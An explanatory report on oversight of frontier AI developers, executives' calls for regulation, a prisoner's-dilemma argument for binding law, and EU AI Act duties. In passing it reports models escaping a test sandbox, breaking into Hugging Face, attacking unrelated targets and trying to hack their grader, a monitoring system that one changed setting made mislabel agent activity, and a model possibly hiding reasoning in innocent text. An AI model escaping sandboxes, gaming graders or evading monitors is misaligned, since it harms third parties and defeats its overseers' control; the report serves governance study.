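# European AI regulation as a model, and the role of outside critics in scrutinising AI developers

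## Who checks an AI developer: staff, auditors, critics and governments

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. They exclude the many businesses that only build products on another firm's model. Scrutiny focuses on developers because they control what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and both carry over to every product that runs on the model.

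For most of their history, AI developers have relied on self-governance, in which each company sets, checks and enforces its own safety rules and no outside power can compel it. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic decided not to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. It explained in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that the model's capabilities had grown too sharply, and it gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic made this decision alone, though it may well have been the right one.

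That arrangement is now under pressure from both EU regulation and the companies' own leaders. The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and since 2 August 2026 the EU has been able to enforce its rules for the most capable models. Company leaders have also begun to ask for outside checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their firms with access close to an employee's, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support. There is still disagreement about who should do the checking and what powers they should have.

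### One model from training to release

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the documents it published around the launch show who made the safety decisions.

OpenAI first had to decide whether to keep training. In July, during internal tests, OpenAI models other than Astra had escaped a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August.

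A model that can hack and act alone could also be dangerous inside the company, so OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests (tests of whether a model respects the limits people place on it) before staff could use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, a period of restricted use followed before Astra became more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

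OpenAI also had to decide how dangerous the model was. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened against intrusion, without giving it any hints. Astra produced a working attack on a browser build that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and adapted it to the official release in another 12. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on the company's own scale for hacking ability. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical level is defined by attacks on hardened systems, OpenAI's in-house evidence seems to have decided the rating.

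The last decision was the release. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, received an internal report on safeguards and made a recommendation. The company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also kept control of the published record, and on 22 September it corrected the card's figures for a health test it had misconfigured.

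Outsiders supplied evidence along the way. In OpenAI's account, none of them had a vote.

### Safety frameworks and laws

The scale with "Critical" at the top comes from a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at set danger levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. If a model reaches Critical for hacking, the policy requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board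 committee oversees the process. OpenAI therefore both wrote the rule and judged when Astra had satisfied it.

A law differs from a company's own policy because legislators write it, the company cannot amend it, and a public authority can punish a breach. OpenAI now keeps two documents that show the contrast. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. When it published this framework in May, OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current law.

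The legal document, however, defines harm more broadly. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas the voluntary framework concerns events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The legal document also covers the manipulation of public opinion, which is not one of the three abilities the voluntary framework tracks. It is much looser about outside help, stating that OpenAI "may" consult independent experts.

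A law can also require both a company-written policy and an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to write and publish their own framework and to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law.

### The four kinds of checker

**Ethics or safety teams** are employees whose job is to find and reduce harm from their company's AI. They see problems first and in most detail. But they answer to managers who want to launch, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Their employer can also reorganise them at will. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an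 entry in a public database of AI incidents. Even when these teams do good work, they have trouble persuading outsiders. Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that companies rarely share the results of internal audits, and that outsiders do not regard such audits as independent.

**Independent evaluators** test a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, while **independent auditors** check a company's practices and claims against a stated standard. SecureBio, an evaluator, tests models for biological risks before release. It has published reports separately from the developers and follows a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations. Funding and access are both weak points. Charities have filled much of the funding gap, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*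 calls their support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund paid for by the companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which third parties can complement "where appropriate". Embedded evaluators have more access, close to an employee's, because they work inside the company.

**External critics**, who may be academics, journalists, campaigners, clergy or bloggers, judge a company in public without sharing its incentives, and usually without inside access. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained clearly why they matter in a speech that the Vatican published. He said that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. Olah (2026) listed commercial survival, the race to stay at the research frontier, geopolitics,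 pride and ambition, and asked for people outside those pressures who are "willing to say hard things". *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model on the forum LessWrong, is an example of such criticism, based on what OpenAI had chosen to publish. It mostly accepted the finding about hacking but rejected other claims in the system card as unjustified, including the claim that the model could not hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

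**Regulators** are public authorities that enforce a law. For the most capable models in the EU, the regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It can inspect a model without the developer's invitation. The AI Act allows it access through APIs (software connections for sending requests to a model) and through further technical means, including source code. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft rules that specified those means: the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This access is useful only to people with the expertise to interpret what they find, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough of them.

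| Checker | Who pays | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics or safety team | The developer | Most internal systems and test results | What the employer approves | What management allows them to block |
| Independent evaluator or auditor | Donors, governments or the developer | Usually the model through an API; sometimes internal systems | What the access agreement permits | Nothing directly |
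| External critic | Donors, readers, universities or nobody | Public products and documents, and leaks | Anything lawful | Nothing directly |
| Regulator | Taxpayers | Whatever the law lets it demand | Its decisions, without trade secrets | Sale or use of a model, where the law gives that power |

These categories overlap. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is a government body, but it acted as an evaluator when it tested Astra. It reported its findings and had no power to delay the launch.

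### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test measures what a system does under set conditions. An audit examines whether the company developing the system behaves as it claims, including whether its monitoring works, who can steal its models, and what happens when a safety team objects to a launch. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for all such activities and reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work by third parties with deep access to non-public information. At the end of 2025, they judged that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist by that standard. Most outside work tested models, and comparatively little examined how companies governed risk.

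The difference matters because a model can pass its tests while the company that runs it has weak defences. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. As Charnock and colleagues recount, METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. Someone who could only send the model questions from outside would almost certainly have missed this. Equally, an audit of paperwork and procedures would not reveal that a model can break into a hardened browser.

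### Independence and access

A checker's independence depends on who can reward or punish them by paying them, choosing them, editing their report or refusing their next visit. Access means what the checker can see. Safety staff have a lot of access but little independence, and critics generally have the reverse.

Public funding alone does not give an auditor enough access. The British government funds the AI Security Institute, so the institute does not depend on fees from OpenAI. Yet OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor the model during long tasks with tools. The institute's connection to the model also failed to supply up to 80 per cent of the summaries of the model's reasoning on long simulated cyberattacks. The institute reported that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring,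 but because of these limits it made no claim about whether monitoring would work.

Better access does not make a checker more independent, and it can make it less so. Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill for access could lose that access by offending the developer. Embedded evaluators have the most to lose because they see the most. A regulator can in principle have both access and independence, since the law gives it access, provided that it has the expertise to use what it finds and enough distance from the firms it supervises.

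### Three positions

Supporters of binding law want public authorities to set minimum duties, demand information and punish breaches, and many of them treat the EU's AI Act as a model. Supporters of voluntary commitments want developers to write their own frameworks and revise them as the technology changes. Some of them suspect that regulation will end up serving the largest firms, a problem known as regulatory capture. A third position emphasises independent scrutiny, both by auditors with deep access and by critics without access. Many people hold more than one of these views. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want private auditors to carry out most of the scrutiny while governments accredit them and penalise negligence.

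The disagreements are largely about facts. One is whether a company will keep a promise that means giving up a launch if nobody can force it to. Others are whether an auditor who needs a developer's invitation can publish what the developer would rather hide, and whether a critic with only public documents can change what a developer does. It is also disputed whether governments that can compel developers use that power well enough to justify the cost, or whether the largest firms adapt to the rules while smaller ones struggle.

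## Why executives ask governments to regulate them

Businesses usually resist limits on what they may build and sell. But on 30 November 2026, leaders of three frontier developers called for limits within hours of one another, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for a US law. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

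David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. The executives' arguments still deserve to be judged on their merits. They rest on claims about incentives, competition and who has the right to decide.

### Pressures inside the company

Chris Olah made the argument about incentives at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. He listed commercial, scientific and political pressures, and said they will influence people in the laboratories even though he believes many of them sincerely intend to do the right thing. If so, a sincere promise from management is weak evidence, because the people making it may not notice how much the pressure has affected their judgement.

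Anthropic is a good example. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, the company was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

Olah, though, asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing" rather than a law, and hoped to find these critics among religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments. A company can ignore such critics. The argument from incentives therefore supports outside scrutiny, but does not by itself show that the outsiders need the power to compel. Governments face these pressures too. The geopolitical pressure on them is at least as strong, and Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, observe that countries have a growing stake in developing the most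 capable systems.

### Competition between companies

The argument for mandatory rules rests mostly on competitive pressure. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, acting alone, paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the company said it did so "at a real competitive cost". VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's conclusion that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

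An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Firms A and B share a market worth $20 billion. Each can be cautious, finishing its safety tests before release, or it can race. If both make the same choice, they earn $10 billion each. If only one races, it earns $16 billion and the cautious firm earns $4 billion. But each firm that races also adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost both firms $30 billion each, whoever caused it. Each racing firm thus lowers the expected profit of both by $3 billion. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

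| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 13 |
| **A races** | A 13, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

If developer B holds back, developer A earns 13 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A earns 4 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both race and earn 4, although each would earn 10 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A public promise by A to hold back does not solve it, because B does better by racing even if A keeps the promise.

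Racing is worth $3 billion more than caution in either column, so a law deters it if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds $3 billion. A fine slightly above $3 billion is enough if inspectors catch every breach, but it has to exceed $12 billion if they catch one in four. Better detection therefore lets a smaller fine deter racing, which helps explain why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies as well as penalties.

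The example depends on several assumptions, and some of them are open to doubt.

- **Racing has to pay.** Here a firm gains $6 billion in sales by racing and loses $3 billion in expected accident costs. If the accident would cost each firm $70 billion, racing would cost $7 billion in expectation and a selfish firm would be cautious without any law. Executives who warn of catastrophe therefore have to explain why their own firms keep going.
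- **Caution must not bring large rewards of its own.** If it attracted staff and customers worth more than $3 billion, both firms would choose it unprompted.
- **The firms must be unable to police each other.** Suppose they face the same choice every few months and can see what the other did. A can threaten to race forever if B races once. B would then gain $3 billion now and lose $6 billion in every later round, so the threat works if B values the next round's profit at least a third as much as this round's.
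- **The law has to reach every serious competitor.** A third firm beyond its reach could race, take customers from the other two and expose them to its accidents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer through a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls these effects very strong but still asks for a law, so they are evidently not strong enough to make one unnecessary.

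The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company leading the race to the top also speeds up the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which isn't worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei accepts that leading the field speeds it up, and that a company in second place can still push others to raise their standards, though less strongly.

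Whether a voluntary pact could work depends on the third assumption. Firms would have to see each other's conduct and expect to deal with each other again. Secrecy makes the first condition harder to meet. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, could remove the second, since a firm far enough ahead might not need to worry about retaliation. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination between companies are also legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

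China is the obvious example of a competitor that an American law would not cover. Amodei wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and also to reach an agreement with it. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the proposed deal, under which both countries would test models before release, limit recursive self-improvement and retain the option of a joint pause. The institute sees a tension between the two aims because the more China expects the restrictions to last, the less reason it has to sign.

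Finally, the table includes only the firms' money. An accident that cost the public a trillion dollars would not change any number in it. The level of caution that two companies would welcome from a regulator could therefore be much too low for everyone else.

### Who has the right to decide

The executives' argument about legitimacy is that even a company with perfect judgement and no rivals would be making choices for people who never agreed to them. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They do not think good engineering would settle the matter, because even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

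Olah made the point more broadly, arguing that computer scientists know how to build a model, but that philosophy, religion and society at large should also help decide what character it has and how it deals with the world. Olah's most concrete example was economic. A few wealthy countries develop most AI, which may displace human labour on a very large scale, and nobody has a mechanism for sharing the gains with the rest of the world. An evaluator checking for dangerous capabilities would not address that problem.

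Karpf accepts much of this reasoning but uses it to argue against Amodei. If a handful of companies should not control the technology, Karpf sees no reason to let one of their chief executives decide how fast it develops, or to let the industry regulate itself. This objection is stronger against agreements among developers than against a draft law, which legislators can rewrite or reject.

### How the requests grew

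Executives began asking for regulation long before 2026. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should require independent audits and create an agency to license developers of the most capable models, with the power to revoke those licences. Two months later, Amodei asked the same subcommittee for compulsory safety tests before release, some by third parties, and compared AI models with cars and aeroplanes.

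Anthropic then spent several years supporting milder rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were foreseeable but their exact form was not. Regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and a law written too early might have produced pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic decided that the best course was transparency, with developers disclosing their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents so that legislators could use that evidence later. The company supported transparency laws in California and New York, and Illinois's SB 315.

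In that essay, published in June 2026, Amodei judged that transparency was no longer enough. The main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had kept from the general public in April. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the web page accompanying the essay, Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft, with the power to block a dangerous model or reverse its release.

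Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The developer would also need to have earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The framework covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The essay adds protections against political favouritism, so that a government could not block a model because it disliked the company.

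The proposal is less precise about who does the testing. In the essay, a qualified third party tests the model, but in the framework's summary, developers run their own tests and at least one independent evaluator publishes a review of those tests and of the company's risk reports. An evaluator who reviews a developer's tests learns much less than one who tests the model directly, and a legislator drafting the bill would have to choose between the two arrangements.

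By September the concern had shifted from releases to the speed of development. Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI progress had accelerated sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that graded them. Similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

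In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a lot from them, so an extra year or two had become valuable. The essay proposed embedded evaluators in every frontier company, then coordination among democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

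The second part of the essay, on 30 November, turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of their substance:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
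3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, and they would check whether its safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. **A speed limit.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the period.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Improvements in safety and security would have to keep up with improvements in capability.

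Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use, as well as commercial releases, through a defined administrative process. This goes well beyond the June proposal, which concerned deployment. The Hugging Face incident shows why it matters. OpenAI's models did their damage during internal tests, so a check at release would have come too late. Amodei strengthens the plan by also asking that states be allowed to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that companies that obey the rules can still be liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness.

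The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, estimates from its modelling that the speed limit, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. That estimate is very uncertain and rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one.

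### Where the executives disagree

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed proposals, and they differ on the points that would matter most in a law.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | Government licenses the outside testers | Altman proposed licences for developers in 2023; the November 2026 memo names no licensing body |
| **Pausing** | No general halt, but a waiting period before a new model can help to build the next | No step past a capability threshold until a company shows that its safeguards are sufficient |
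| **Outside audits** | Compulsory testing and embedded evaluators, by law | An outside evaluator in the June 2026 proposal; a voluntary promise of embedded evaluators |
| **Power to block a release** | The government, which could also block training and internal use | Not the evaluator in the June proposal; nobody named in November |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals differ most clearly on the power to block a release. OpenAI published its framework for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic did, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's version cannot stop a deployment. In the two-firm example, such an evaluator would make detection more likely but impose no penalty. Publicity might partly substitute for a fine, but only if it hurt the company more than racing helped it.

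OpenAI's November memo has bolder aims. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment. They want limits on AI's capability relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. But as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary on the memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

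Altman and Brockman do suggest a way to measure progress, so that criticism seems a little harsh. They favour perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and a lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, provided that everyone uses the same text. However, training by trial and error, or better tools, can make a model more capable at hacking or research without improving its text prediction. Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure.

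In June Amodei told ABC News, for *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), that a pause would work only if every relevant player agreed to it, including geopolitical adversaries, and if outsiders could verify it. He thought the world should "at least try", but said of China, "I don't trust China at all." By November he was arguing that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and developers can build it safely. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The two differ mainly over how long the safety work will take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China,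 and so does not think a domestic law would be enough.

Hassabis and Suleyman have committed themselves to less, in statements too general for a legislator to draft a law from. The pact Hassabis endorsed rests on the principle that humans must always control AI, and he looked forward to "working with governments to get this balance right." That leaves open who would hold a licence, conduct an audit or stop a release. Suleyman had already said in September that companies should not create things they cannot control and that regulation is not automatically bad, as Gao (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*.

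Congress may soon have to choose between these versions. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders want to pass an AI bill, although the White House may be unenthusiastic about it.

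## The case for binding law on the European pattern

If Congress does pass an AI bill, it can study the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. In September, Amodei called for slower progress and outside evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of what he called for was already binding in Europe, and that Amodei did not mention Europe in his essay.

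Constantin is right about testing, security and incident reporting, but the European rules do much less about the speed of development. The exact wording matters because even well-informed accounts of the Act get some details wrong.

### Which models the rules cover

Much of the AI Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for these high-risk uses. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor notes that the amendment did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules apply to the model itself, however customers use it.

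The Act's definition, printed alongside *Article 55* in an online edition, covers models that show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many other products. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can still apply to a model that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A business that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers extend to any company offering a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

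The most capable models carry extra duties because they pose systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale through the products built on it, and significantly affects the EU market. That effect can result from the model's reach or from its actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

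Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model qualifies as having systemic risk if suitable technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers.

Developers could argue about test results for months, so Article 51 adds a shortcut. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

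training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days.

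A developer can count the arithmetic before training starts, when there is no model to test, but the count is a crude measure of danger. The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less arithmetic, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. To address this, Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary and allows it to designate a smaller model.

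### What developers have to do

Article 53 gives every developer of a general-purpose model (a "provider", in the Act's language) four main duties:

1. **Technical documentation.** The developer records how it trained and tested the model, with the results, and gives this to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
2. **Information for customers.** Companies that build on the model must receive enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and to meet their own obligations.
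3. **Copyright.** The developer needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights-holders who have opted out.
4. **Training data.** The developer publishes a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and other details are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, unless the model poses systemic risk. The article requires developers to publish only a summary of the training content, so it gives outside critics little to examine.

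Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer must also notify the Commission when it knows it is building such a model.

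These duties are broad enough to cover much of what OpenAI did before releasing Astra, such as having the model attack a hardened browser. But Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough, which risks to examine or how many days count as undue delay. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 July 2025, supplies the missing detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, put their names to the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

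The Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. Under Articles 53 and 55, a developer can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard for meeting a law. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

About 26 companies signed the Code at the start, according to Kroet (2025) of Euronews. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", as TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation. No Chinese company was on the first list, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still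 not on the later one.

In August 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported that Meta had accepted a European code on labelling content made with AI, despite objecting to another.

The Commission promises signatories of the Code less administrative work and more legal certainty. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Signatories may also pay smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when setting a fine, but does not guarantee a reduction.

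A signatory must write a safety framework that explains how it will find, analyse and reduce systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk it identifies, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. METR's (2025) template for companies includes sections on deciding which risks are acceptable, estimating when models will reach higher risk tiers, monitoring models after release and assigning responsibility inside the firm. The company must also set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, including its own staff.

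The developer still writes its own framework and proposes its own risk levels, much as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. But a regulator can now demand the reasoning behind those choices and reject it.

Before putting a model on the market, a company sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only when this is necessary to reduce risks. They do not have to publish summaries if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. They keep detailed safety records for at least ten years.

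**Incident reports.** The serious incidents listed in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* are deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and major security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. A company's first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with the shortest deadline for critical infrastructure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

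Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model helped cause irreversible damage to a power grid. It has to report the incident by 3 March. If it reports on that day, its updates are due on 31 March, 28 April and 26 May. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. With these deadlines, regulators learn of incidents much sooner than if they waited for a company to mention them in its next system card. AI Frontiers exaggerates in saying this gives them "real-time visibility", because some first reports can take 15 days.

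Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out two exceptions. A company can skip the evaluation if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if the company has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

Evaluators should get access to the model's internal signals, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safety measures. The last matters because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack might still be able to carry one out, and evaluators can measure that ability more reliably when it does not refuse.

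The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator is more troubling. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a company that offers a short deadline or restrictive terms will find it harder to hire them. The effect of the exception therefore depends largely on how strictly the AI Office interprets "reasonable efforts". Article 55 itself requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but does not require an outsider to do either.

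### From an alert to a fine

According to the European Commission's FAQ on its enforcement powers, "technical compliance dialogues" with developers are a first tool of choice for the AI Office, which may use its formal powers when these dialogues are not enough.

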